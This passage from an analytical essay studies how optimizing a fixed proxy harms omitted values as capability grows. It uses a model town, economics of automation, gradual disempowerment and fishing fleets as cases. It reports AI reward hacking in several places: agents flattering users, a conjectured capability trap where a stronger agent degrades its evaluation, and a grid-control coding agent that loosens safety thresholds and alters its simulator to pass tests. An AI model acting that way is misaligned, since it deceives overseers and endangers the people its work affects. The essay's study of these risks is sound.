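In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe how an AI system could come to have weights like these. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and its evaluators score only some of them. Training has given the agent some concern for what people really want, but it also responds to the scores. The share of its behavior that the scores drive is λ, which has nothing to do with the λ of the penalized agent above. The effective weight on each aspect is

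- λr + (1 − λ)w if evaluators score it, and
- (1 − λ)w if they don't,

where w is how much people value the aspect and r is its weight in the evaluation. With λ = 0.9 and all the other weights equal to 1, the effective weights are 1 and 0.1, as in the town. An agent that responds to nothing but the scores would have λ = 1, which brings back the weight of zero in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

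Their Proposition 1 has three parts. The agent never puts more effort into an unscored aspect than would be best for people, and it puts in less if both its own allocation and the best one give every aspect some effort. The agent's allocation differs from the best one, and people are worse off as a result.

The proof of the first part uses the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which is lowest for the unscored aspects. If the agent gave one of them more effort than is best, it would have to give every other aspect more than is best too, because it equalizes weighted returns and the other ratios are at least as high. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. The argument holds for any budget, so growth doesn't end the neglect, even when it increases the effort that the neglected aspect receives.

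The other two parts need an exception that Wang and Huang don't make. Suppose people value water only a tenth as much as output, so their utility is ln(1 + x) + 0.1 ln(1 + y). At a budget of 5, people do best with 5 units of output and no water. The agent, whose effective weight on water is now 0.01, makes the same choice, so people lose nothing. Growth then creates a conflict, because people want some water once the budget passes 9, but the agent provides none until the budget passes 99.

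An Inada condition in the paper rules out such cases. If the return on the first bit of effort is unbounded for every attribute, the agent gives each one at least some effort. Square roots satisfy this condition, but the logarithms above don't, because their return on the first bit of water is finite. With the proxy √x + 0.1√y, the town always has some water, but only 1/101 of its budget goes to it. At a budget of 20, that is about 0.2 units, less than the 1 unit under the logarithmic proxy. Ruling out the corner therefore guarantees very little, and it guarantees nothing for an attribute with zero weight.

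Wang and Huang also propose using the ratio of effective to true weight to predict which aspects an agent will overdo. For instance, they predict that an agent will flatter its users too much if evaluators care more about pleasing answers than people do. The ratio correctly ranks equally valued aspects, but a scored aspect with a ratio above 1 doesn't always get more effort than is best, as they claim it does. Suppose three aspects each have a true weight of 1 and square-root returns, and their effective weights are 5, 2 and 0.1. They receive 86%, 14% and 0.03% of the effort. The second aspect has a ratio of 2 but gets much less than its optimal share of one third.

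Changing the weights may be an alternative to growth. If training lowered λ from 0.9 to 0.5, the logarithmic town would have 6.3 units of water at a budget of 20. With λ still at 0.9, it would need a budget of about 79 to get the same amount.

Another remedy is to appoint an agent who cares more about the neglected attribute than people do. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study a firm whose manager divides resources between two goals and knows things about them that the firm doesn't. If the firm can measure only one goal well, it does best to reward that one strongly and hire a manager biased toward the other. Raising the reward for the badly measured goal would mostly encourage the manager to game the measure. They suggest this is why some companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who share those goals but give them little bonus pay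 for achieving them.

In the town, an agent that values water ten times as much as people do would exactly offset a λ of 0.9 and split the budget evenly, however large it grew. But if λ fell to 0.5, the same agent would put 17.3 of 20 units into water. Chaigneau and Sahuguet likewise find that bias isn't always useful. A firm should hire a manager who shares its preferences if its measures are perfect or useless, or if the manager knows nothing that the firm doesn't.

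### The worst exchange rates

A proxy that underweights water still counts every attribute, but at the wrong exchange rates. Cross and colleagues prove that any point on the frontier of a bounded feasible set is the optimum of some proxy of this kind, so the worst such proxy leads to the frontier point that people value least. None can do worse, because a proxy that rewards more of every attribute always has its optimum on the frontier.

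This gives some protection. In the logarithmic town, the worst frontier point has all of one attribute and none of the other, but people still prefer it to having neither. A proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if that state lies on the frontier. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus-shaped feasible set where it does, and call such shapes possible but not very natural.

Growth usually improves the worst frontier point. Suppose the budget rises while the cost function and the lower bounds stay the same. Any state on the new frontier can be moved to the old one by reducing its attributes toward their lower bounds until it fits the old budget. The resulting state has no more of any attribute, so people can't prefer it to the original. Every new frontier state is therefore at least as good as some old one, so the worst can't get worse. In the logarithmic town, the worst point's U rises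 from 3.04 at a budget of 20 to 4.62 at a budget of 100.

Growth can still lower U if the optimizer changes its mix as the frontier expands, because the best state at a budget of 20 has a higher U (4.80) than the worst state at a budget of 100.

Growth can lower the worst point on the frontier by adding a plan that gives up much of one good for more of another. Suppose the restaurant from Cross and colleagues can serve 60 meals at a satisfaction level of 8 or 100 meals at a level of 4, and U is the geometric mean of meals and satisfaction. These plans are worth 21.9 and 20. The cooks could always have served 100 worse meals, but any proxy that rises with satisfaction would have scored that plan lower than 100 meals at a level of 4. Then the restaurant buys a machine that reheats frozen food, and it can serve 300 meals at a level of 1. This plan is worth only 17.3, but it is on the frontier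 because no other plan serves as many meals. Some proxy that rises with both meals and satisfaction will now score it highest. If a later machine can reheat more than 400 meals at the same level, that plan is worth more than 20, and the worst point is again the 100-meal plan, worth 20.

The worst proxy may also be unlikely. Cross and colleagues note that, even assuming training favors simple objectives, its probability could be almost anything depending on how one measures simplicity.

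Still, growth could make a proxy less likely to eliminate an attribute, as in the logarithmic town. Suppose water's weight relative to output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.001 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. About 67% of these proxies leave the town with none of one attribute at a budget of 9, 33% at 99, and practically 0% at 999. If the proxies were linear, nearly all would eliminate one attribute at every budget.

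## Omitted attributes that the optimizer needs as inputs

In the examples so far, the omitted attribute only used up resources, so the optimizer could cut it without lowering the proxy. But many things people value also help to produce what the proxy measures. Sick workers produce less, so an optimizer that counts only output may still have a reason to keep workers healthy.

Suppose the town divides ten units of resources between its workers' health, y, and other inputs such as machines, which get the remaining 10 − y. Output is

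x = A√(y(10 − y)),

where A is the general level of productivity. The town produces nothing without health, and nothing without machines. The proxy counts only output, so the optimizer chooses y = 5, which gives x = 5A. If the town had started with 2 units of health, the optimizer would have raised it to 5, even though its proxy omits health.

This choice doesn't depend on A, so growth that makes all production more efficient multiplies output and leaves health at 5. If growth instead increases the town's resources to g units, the optimizer puts g/2 into health.

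### The step of the proof that fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the cost function C is strictly increasing in every attribute. Here the constraint is C(x, y) = x − A√(y(10 − y)) ≤ 0, so C increases with health, y, only when y is above 5. Below 5, the assumption fails because more health lowers C and makes room for more output.

The proof of Theorem 1 begins by lowering the omitted attribute to free resources for the mentioned one. With A = 1, this works at first. Cutting health from 6 to 5.9 raises the highest possible output from 4.90 to 4.92. But cutting it from 5 to 4.9 lowers output slightly, so the optimizer stops at 5.

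*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* similarly argues that if careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, an AI agent scored only on accuracy will also become more coherent. The unscored aspect can "free-ride" on the scored one, so the agent neglects it less, but still neglects it somewhat unless the two are perfectly correlated.

### How much health the optimizer keeps

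The optimizer spends half its resources on health, no matter how much people value it, because health and machines contribute equally to output. If output were A × y^0.1 × (10 − y)^0.9, the optimizer would spend only 1 of its 10 units on health.

If people value health for its own sake and don't value the machines, the optimizer always provides too little health. At the peak of the output curve, a little more health barely lowers output. Going from 5 to 5.5 units reduces it by only 0.5%. If U is the geometric mean of output and health, people do best with 7.5 units of health at every A. The optimizer's choice gives them 12% less U than 7.5 units would, and growth in A never narrows this gap.

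The optimizer also protects only the health that production needs. Retired people's health trades off against output, as clean water did, so it falls to its lower bound.

### A technology that works without people

Now suppose that engineers invent machines that can also produce on their own. With A = 1, output becomes

x = √(y(10 − y)) + M(10 − y),

where M is the productivity of machines working alone. The optimizer now chooses y = 5(1 − M/√(1 + M²)). In the table, U is again the geometric mean of output and health. The fourth column shows how much output the optimizer would lose if it had to do without workers entirely and put everything into machines.

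| M | Health | Output | Output lost without workers | U | Best possible U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 12.07 | 17% | 4.20 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 30.81 | 2.6% | 2.81 | 10.09 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 100.25 | 0.25% | 1.58 | 16.60 |

The proxy is the same in every row, and the new machines only add to what the town can do. The town could keep 5 units of health and still produce more than before, but output rises twentyfold while U falls by more than two thirds.

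Earlier, when the proxy included a single attribute, growth had to raise U because the omitted attributes were already at their lower bounds. Here the omitted attribute starts well above its lower bound, and growth removes the optimizer's reason to keep it there. Whether people lose depends on how they value the two goods. If U were the sum of output and health, it would rise from 10 to about 100.

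Health depends only on the ratio of M to A. If A and M are both 3, health is 1.46, the same as when both are 1. Growth that favors machines working alone removes the protection. Whether growth takes that form depends partly on which technologies people choose to develop.

The loss can also be sudden. Suppose the town puts each unit of resources into a factory either with workers or without. A factory with workers yields at most 0.5 units of output per unit of resources, and one without yields M. When M rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the optimizer switches from using only factories with workers to using only factories without them, and health drops from 5 to 0 for a 2% gain in output. Until the switch, optimizing the proxy would have seemed good for people.

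### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It claims that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human labor and thought. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI takes over most of the work, these institutions lose much of their incentive to serve people.

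Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and governments that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. The pursuit of profit and national strength therefore plays the role of the town's proxy, even without a single optimizer or an AI that seeks power. They also expect the decline to start early, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills a job requires once they foresee that machines will do it.

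They describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps through redistribution, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The town's falling health resembles absolute disempowerment. A measure of living standards could miss the relative kind.

Human labor hasn't always been as valuable as it is now. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the industrial age as a golden age for workers, in which labor became the bottleneck and its average return rose to about 20 times what people need to subsist. If machines can do all human work, they add to the supply of labor, and wages fall as machines accumulate.

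### The comparison with resource-rich states

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a source such as oil rather than from taxing citizens. Governments that depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and skilled work have had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. A government with oil money needs much less from its people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

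The town's formula fits this story if the optimizer is a government, the proxy is its revenue, and M is the income from oil wells. As M rises, the government spends less on the population, even though the country could afford to spend more.

The comparison may understate the problem, since an oil state still needs people to staff its army and its offices. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers can refuse orders and rulers have to fear revolt, but AI could weaken both checks. They also think redistribution isn't a complete answer, because the state gains economic power over people if they live on its payments instead of paying taxes to it.

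Resource wealth doesn't always have this effect. *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (2026) models communities that depend on extractive industries and finds that they can end up with either a resource curse or a diversified economy, depending on their initial human and social capital. In the town, the starting point makes no difference because the optimizer always moves to the same best split. Real institutions adjust more slowly and pursue more than one goal, so what people build before the new revenue arrives may strongly affect the outcome.

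Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organized resistance and social conflict, which have often changed the course of technologies. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

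The timing of resistance may matter more than whether it happens. In the town, workers who can stop all production at M = 0 can stop only 17% of it at M = 1 and 2.6% at M = 3. A strike is most effective before the machines are good, when people have the least reason to call one. Voting doesn't weaken in the same way, unless governments stop respecting the results.

### Whether wages would protect people

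*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and the production function changes from multiplying computing power and human skill to adding them. The town's new technology makes a similar change by adding the term M(10 − y).

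After this change, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Labor's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, compared with less than 10^28 for all human brains combined.

But Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before any automation. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as they did before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive market already puts everyone where they add most to output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone.

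The town's workers fare worse because they can't set up such a zone without machines, and the optimizer controls all ten units of resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete for them. The combined income from labor and those resources would still rise, but this helps workers only if they own some of the resources. Owning them can protect workers even when production no longer requires their labor.

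Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefits to workers "much less assured" in their published reply, *Discussion*. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

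### The economists' reply: people remain the bottleneck

The town loses its workers' health because machines can replace them. Many economists expect that some human work will remain hard to replace, and that its value will then rise as machines improve. Suppose output is

x = 1/(1/y + 1/(M(10 − y))),

so that it can never exceed y, however good the machines are. The optimizer then spends 5 units on health when M is 1, 7.5 when M is 9, and about 9.1 when M is 100. Better machines make people the scarce input, and the same proxy now leads to more spending on them. The reverse also holds: if a new technology let each unit of health do the work of nine while M stayed at 1, the optimizer would spend only 2.5 units on it. People would be as essential as before, but the town would need less of what keeps them well.

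*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops the bottleneck argument with US data. It models production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks (this elasticity describes production, not what people value). Automating tasks that account for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, would then multiply GDP by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of about 19% (the paper gives 18%). The gain is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 it would be 50%, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

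Workers' long-run prospects depend on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the rest with infinite productivity raises output about 3.6-fold, after which growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Labor's share of income rises towards 100% in that case, but falls to zero if machines can eventually do every task.

Current growth figures would not show which future is coming. In a simulation based on the history of US private business, Jones and Tonetti find that growth follows nearly the same path in both cases for about 75 years. In a faster simulation, based on the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people.

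The history of computing supports the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while people have not become 100 million times more productive. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. But during this period people had to do everything that computers couldn't, so the history can't settle whether AI will do those tasks too.

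*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones.

Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow because computing power is expensive. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which people remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

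### Which human inputs might last

The high cost of automating a task protects workers only while computing power is limited. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks, many of which are easy for people but hard for machines. If computing power stops growing at some finite level, people can keep these tasks just because automating them is too expensive. If it grows without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, and Restrepo assumes there is no such task.

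Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar dividing line for tasks in general. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks still too complex for machines, but they collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the paper's simulations for a figure in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages alone wouldn't show that workers are safe.

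Another candidate is human checking of the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight will hold growth back. Competent human checkers would then be valuable to anyone who needs the work to be correct. An optimizer that pursues a measured score has less use for them, since it needs only work that scores well. Even people who need checkers may need only a few, which would leave everyone else's health unprotected.

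People also supply savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation. If automation cuts wages too quickly, there can be too little money to continue it. Automation stops depending on workers' savings at what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, when income from machines and artificial labor is enough to finance further automation.

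Adding artificial labor always brings breakaway closer, but total labor income falls if artificial labor replaces people easily and rises if it doesn't. Near full automation, average pay in the remaining human jobs can hold steady or rise while total labor income shrinks, because there are fewer such jobs. Edhan and Hellman find that investors' best plan can be to start relying less on workers' savings before breakaway, while those savings still bring a net benefit, in anticipation of the fall in workers' income.

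## Growth that makes worse states reachable

The town's new machines harmed its workers by removing the optimizer's reason to keep them healthy. Technology can also do harm more directly, by making worse states reachable, as when new pumps can drain an aquifer that the old ones couldn't reach.

Suppose again that an attribute at level s is worth ln(1 + s) to people when s is 0 or more, and s when s is negative. U is the sum of these values for output x and clean water y, and x + y can't exceed the budget. Negative water means lasting damage, such as salt in the aquifer. With a budget of 10 and a lower bound of 0, the optimizer produces 10 units of output and leaves no water, so U is about 2.40.

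A new technology then doubles the budget to 20 and lowers the bound to −5. The optimizer reduces water to −5, and because each unit of water given up allows another unit of output, output reaches 25. U is now ln 26 − 5, or about −1.74, so people are worse off than before even though output has risen by 150%. If the budget had doubled without the bound moving, U would have risen to 3.04.

| Budget | U, bound 0 | U, bound −1 | U, bound −5 | U, bound −10 |
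|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.48 | −2.23 | −6.96 |
| 20 | 3.04 | 2.09 | −1.74 | −6.57 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.62 | −0.34 | −5.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 1.91 | −3.08 |

U increases down every column, as it did when the lower bound stayed fixed, and decreases along every row. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 offsets a drop of only about 0.68 in the bound. Offsetting a drop of 5 would require a budget of about 1,627.

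An enforced floor of 0 would prevent the loss, since the new pumps wouldn't change what the optimizer may do.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Suppose the budget rises by a small amount Δg while the lower bound falls by a small amount Δb. The optimizer puts the new budget and the resources freed from water into output, which rises by Δg + Δb. Let m be the number of extra units of output that people would need to make up for losing one unit of water. They end up worse off if

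m × Δb > Δg + Δb, or equivalently (m − 1) × Δb > Δg.

With the utility function above, m is 1 + x once water is at 0 or below, so people lose if Δb exceeds Δg/x. One more unit of budget makes up for a drop of 0.1 in the bound when output is 10, but only 0.001 when output is 1,000. A budget that grows by 2% a year can therefore offset a drop of at most about 0.02 units a year, however large the economy is.

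If the bound falls in proportion to the budget, growth first raises U and then lowers it. Suppose the optimizer can always push water down to −1% of the budget. U rises from 2.31 at a budget of 10 to a peak of about 3.63 at 99, then falls, reaching 0 at about 650. Someone watching U during the rise would have no reason to expect the decline.

The result depends heavily on how well output can replace water. If U were x + y, m would be 1 and a falling bound would never hurt anyone. Suppose instead that U is the constant-elasticity function and the town starts with 9 units of output and 1 of water. At an elasticity of substitution of 1.70, if new technology lowers the bound from 1 to 0.5, people break even if the budget grows from 10 to about 11.9. At an elasticity of 0.4, no amount of growth makes up for a drop in the bound from 1 to 0.97.

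### Fishing fleets

Fishing is a well-documented physical example. Vessel owners count the catch and the costs but not the fish left in the sea, and better equipment makes fishing worthwhile when fewer fish are left.

FAO's *Bioeconomic Models*, part of a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains the standard Gordon–Schaefer model. A fish stock B grows by rB(1 − B/K) a year, where r is its natural growth rate and K is the largest stock the environment can support. Growth is fastest when the stock is at half of K. Each vessel catches qB a year, where q is its catchability, the fraction of the stock that one vessel takes. If fish sell for p a tonne and a vessel costs c a year to run, a fleet of f vessels makes a profit of

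(pqB − c) × f.

Under open access, anyone may fish. Vessels enter while fishing is profitable and leave when they lose money. The fleet stops changing when revenue per unit of effort, pqB, equals its cost, c, where p is the price of fish, q is catchability, and B is the stock. The stock has then fallen to c/(pq), so if catchability doubles, this level halves.

In FAO's example, p is $60, c is $30,000, q is 0.0004, r is 0.36 and K is 3.5 million tonnes. The open-access stock is therefore 1.25 million tonnes. There are 578 vessels, and each catches 500 tonnes a year, just enough to cover its costs. The other rows below change only the catchability, q.

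| Catchability q | Open-access stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2,500,000 | 257,000 | 514 |
| 0.0004 | 1,250,000 | 289,000 | 578 |
| 0.0008 | 625,000 | 185,000 | 369 |
| 0.0016 | 312,500 | 102,000 | 204 |

Better equipment increases the catch at first, because a stock near its maximum hardly grows. Once the stock is below half of K, better equipment reduces the catch as well as the stock. The fleet's profit is zero in every row.

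The open-access stock acts as an economic lower bound, since vessels could catch the remaining fish but would lose money doing so. In the model, fishing therefore never wipes out a stock. FAO adds that this is correct only if enough fish remain to sustain a population. If catchability keeps rising, c/(pq) will eventually fall below any such threshold.

FAO also lists constant technology among the model's assumptions, so each row of the table describes a separate fishery at equilibrium, which a real fishery may never reach. In *Rethinking the commons problem*, Squires and Vestergaard (2018) argue that the equilibrium stocks of the standard models may not exist when technology keeps improving and knowledge spreads between fishers. They conclude that the commons problem is worse than standard analysis suggests.

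### How fast catching power grows

The University of British Columbia reports that its researchers analyzed more than 50 studies and found that equipment such as GPS and fishfinders increases catching power by an average of 2% a year. *Technological development in fisheries management* puts the average at 3.2% a year and notes that managers often ignore this growth. If prices and costs stayed the same, the open-access stock would halve every 35 years at 2% growth and every 22 years at 3.2%.

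Engelhard traced the fishing power of British North Sea trawlers over 120 years, from sail to steam to motor, and found that it sometimes jumped within a few years and sometimes stagnated for decades. A limit on days at sea that has worked for 20 years may therefore fail soon after a new type of vessel comes into use.

*Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) cites measured rates of technology creep of 2% to 8% a year and uses 5%, the rate at which its model best reproduces historical global catches. It simulates the world's fisheries to 2100 with continued climate change and different strengths of regulation. In the model, fishing effort responds partly to profit and partly to a target set by society. Profit gets about 5% of the weight under weak regulation and less than 0.005% under strong regulation.

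If fishing technology keeps improving, the global catch under weak regulation stays close to its strongly regulated level until mid-century, then falls to about 50 million tonnes a year by 2100, when less than 3% of the original fish biomass is left. That catch is a third of what strong regulation yields in 2050. Under strong regulation, biomass holds at about 30% of its original level for most of the century, then starts to decline in the last decades.

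In a second set of simulations, catchability stops rising in 2020. Weak and strong regulation then produce similar outcomes, so most of the difference in the first set comes from technology. Scherrer and Galbraith call the contest between technology and regulation a Red Queen race, because regulation has to keep getting stronger to keep the stock steady. Fines would have to keep rising too, as in the town when only output got cheaper.

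Catch and profit are easier to measure than the number of fish in the sea, and under weak regulation both can hold up for decades while the stock shrinks, so the loss can go unnoticed. Something similar seems to have happened in the Lofoten fishery in Norway. Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires (2010), in *Technological Change and the Tragedy of the Commons*, studied 130 years of data from the fishery and found that the decline of the stock had partly cancelled out considerable technological progress.

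Depletion can still be avoided. Since the late 1980s, fishing pressure in Alaska, which relies mainly on strict quotas, has stayed near 30% of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, although the boats have certainly improved. Scherrer and Galbraith also note that regulation is improving most of the stocks that scientists assess. These stocks supply only about half of the reported global catch, and the unassessed stocks are probably in worse condition.

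### A fleet is not a single optimizer

The fishery shows that technology can lower the level to which people push an omitted attribute. It is weaker evidence about a single optimizer, because competition causes much of the damage. A vessel owner who leaves a fish in the sea bears the whole cost of not catching it, while other vessels get most of the benefit.

A single owner of the whole fishery would keep more fish in the water than open access does, even if that owner cared only about long-run profit. With FAO's numbers, profit is highest with 289 vessels and a stock of about 2.4 million tonnes, nearly twice the open-access level. If catchability doubles, the owner's yearly profit rises from $7.8 million to $12.8 million, and the most profitable stock falls only to about 2.1 million tonnes. However good the equipment gets, that stock never falls below half of K, because future catches depend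 on the fish left in the water.

So a single optimizer with a fixed proxy always gains on that proxy when the feasible set expands, but a competitive fleet may not gain even on its own proxy. How well a single owner protects the stock depends on how much it values future profit. If it counted only this year's profit, it would keep fishing until the stock fell to c/(pq), as the competing vessels do. An AI that runs a fishery on yearly targets could therefore do as much damage as open access.

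### New attributes

Growth can also give people new things to value, which an older proxy omits. For example, nobody had to protect the privacy of location data before phones recorded it.

Suppose the town has a budget of 20, all lower bounds are 0, and people come to value a third attribute in the same way as output and water. The optimizer still produces 20 units of output and nothing else, so U stays at 3.04. The best state now has about 6.7 units of each attribute, which raises its U from 4.80 to 6.11. The ideal loss therefore rises from 1.75 to 3.07, even though people are no worse off than before.

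If the new attribute can fall below 0, people end up worse off. With a lower bound of −1, U drops to 2.09. Five new attributes that can each fall to −1 reduce U to −1.74, as does a single attribute that can fall to −5. Many small harms can therefore add up to a catastrophe even if no single attribute can fall very far.

Wang and Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that new attributes of this kind multiply quickly when an AI agent gains tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one tool to the other. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, then with T tools the number of dimensions is at least

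T + α × T(T − 1)/2.

The number of dimensions grows with the square of T. The paper's Proposition 2 states that if evaluation spending grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions that evaluators can score approaches zero. Scoring each dimension costs at least some fixed amount, so the number scored can't grow faster than the spending.

Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and evaluators can score one dimension per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 dimensions, and evaluators can score 53% of them. With 100 tools there are 1,090 dimensions, and they can score 9%. With 1,000 tools they can score about 1%.

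All of these assumptions can fail. If each tool interacts with only five others, however many tools there are, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to T, and evaluators who score one dimension per tool always cover about 29% of them. Wang and Huang also assume that the cost of scoring a dimension doesn't fall towards zero. The technology that adds tools might also lower this cost, and if it fell in proportion to 1/T, a budget proportional to T could keep up with the growth in dimensions.

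They anticipate the objection that a single evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance at once. They reply that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so loses nearly all the information. But U is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it wouldn't neglect any attribute. The score has to respond to every attribute, which may well be hard to achieve, but a single number can do it.

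### More omissions don't always mean more harm

The last part of Proposition 2 states that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. The proof relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, and cites Proposition 1 for this. But Proposition 1 shows only that some distortion exists, not that it rises as coverage falls.

In fact, it can fall. Suppose all dimensions matter equally to people and have square-root returns, and 90% of the agent's behavior responds to scores and 10% reflects what people value. The table shows the percentage by which people fall short of the best outcome. In the fourth column, each scored dimension's reward weight equals its true weight. In the last column, the evaluators keep the total reward weight equal to the number of dimensions, so they concentrate it on the few they can score.

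| Tools | Dimensions | Share scored | Loss, fixed weight per scored dimension | Loss, weight concentrated on scored dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 43% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 23% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 10,009,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

If each scored dimension has a fixed weight, the scores eventually cover so little that they hardly influence the agent, and it spreads its effort almost evenly over everything else out of its own concern for people. With concentrated weights, the agent puts nearly all its effort into the scored dimensions. Wang and Huang's conclusion therefore needs an extra assumption about how strongly evaluators reward what they can still measure. Developers who train hard on a few benchmarks are probably closer to the last column.

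### Welfare that rises and then falls

So far, the evaluation system has been fixed. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that can weaken it, for instance by producing work too complicated to check. They conjecture that there is a threshold of capability. Below it, the agent puts all its resources into its work, and people benefit from every increase in capability. Above it, the agent diverts some resources to degrading the evaluation, and further increases may leave people worse off for a while. They call this range a capability trap.

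In the model, capability is the agent's budget of effort, and the agent's objective never changes. The conjecture is therefore about growth in that budget, and it could explain why an AI behaves well while weak and badly once strong without any change in its goals.

The first half is easy to accept because, with fixed weights, a larger budget increases the effort on every attribute that already gets some, so people must gain. The second half remains unproved, as Wang and Huang partly acknowledge. They assume that evaluation never improves as the agent becomes more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. They also argue that manipulation is unattractive at low capability and attractive at high capability, so its net benefit must cross zero somewhere. To establish a single threshold, they would have to show that it crosses only once, which depends on functions they leave unspecified.

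Wang and Huang also do not derive the agent's motive for gaming the evaluation. In the model behind their proved results, an attribute that drops out of the evaluation loses its reward. This lowers the highest value the agent's objective can reach, so the agent has no reason to make an attribute drop out. The conjecture needs an additional payoff from gaming that grows with capability, which they assume.

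In the town whose lower bound falls by 1% of its budget, growth can produce a rise and then a fall under a fixed proxy. This happens because worse states become reachable, not because anyone tampers with a measurement. Laboratory tests of capability are needed to find out whether real agents have a similar turning point.

### How much people must convey for an objective to be safe

If growth makes more states reachable, people may need to tell an optimizer more about which states they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much information this takes. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. An agent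 acting at random would be unlikely to do either.

In their model, people write a proxy before the agent learns which outcomes it can bring about. The agent then learns this and maximizes the proxy. Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve on average without any information about the world or people's preferences. They think of it as the state of things before anyone deploys the AI.
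- The primordial value is the best that a capable agent can achieve for people on average while maximizing an objective unrelated to their preferences. They expect this to be close to zero and much lower than the contemporary value.

A catastrophe is performance below a chosen safety threshold between these two. Their Theorem 1 states that a proxy which avoids catastrophe must carry at least

D/p

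bits of information about people's true preferences. Here p measures attainability. For each outcome, they take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these averages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

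For example, if these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being available, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. D is divided by p because any single good outcome people name will probably be unavailable, so they have to provide a long list of alternatives.

Language models train on far more than 290 megabytes of text, so that minimum isn't astronomical, although only some of their training text concerns what people value. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers by assuming that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the list needs millions or billions of them. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

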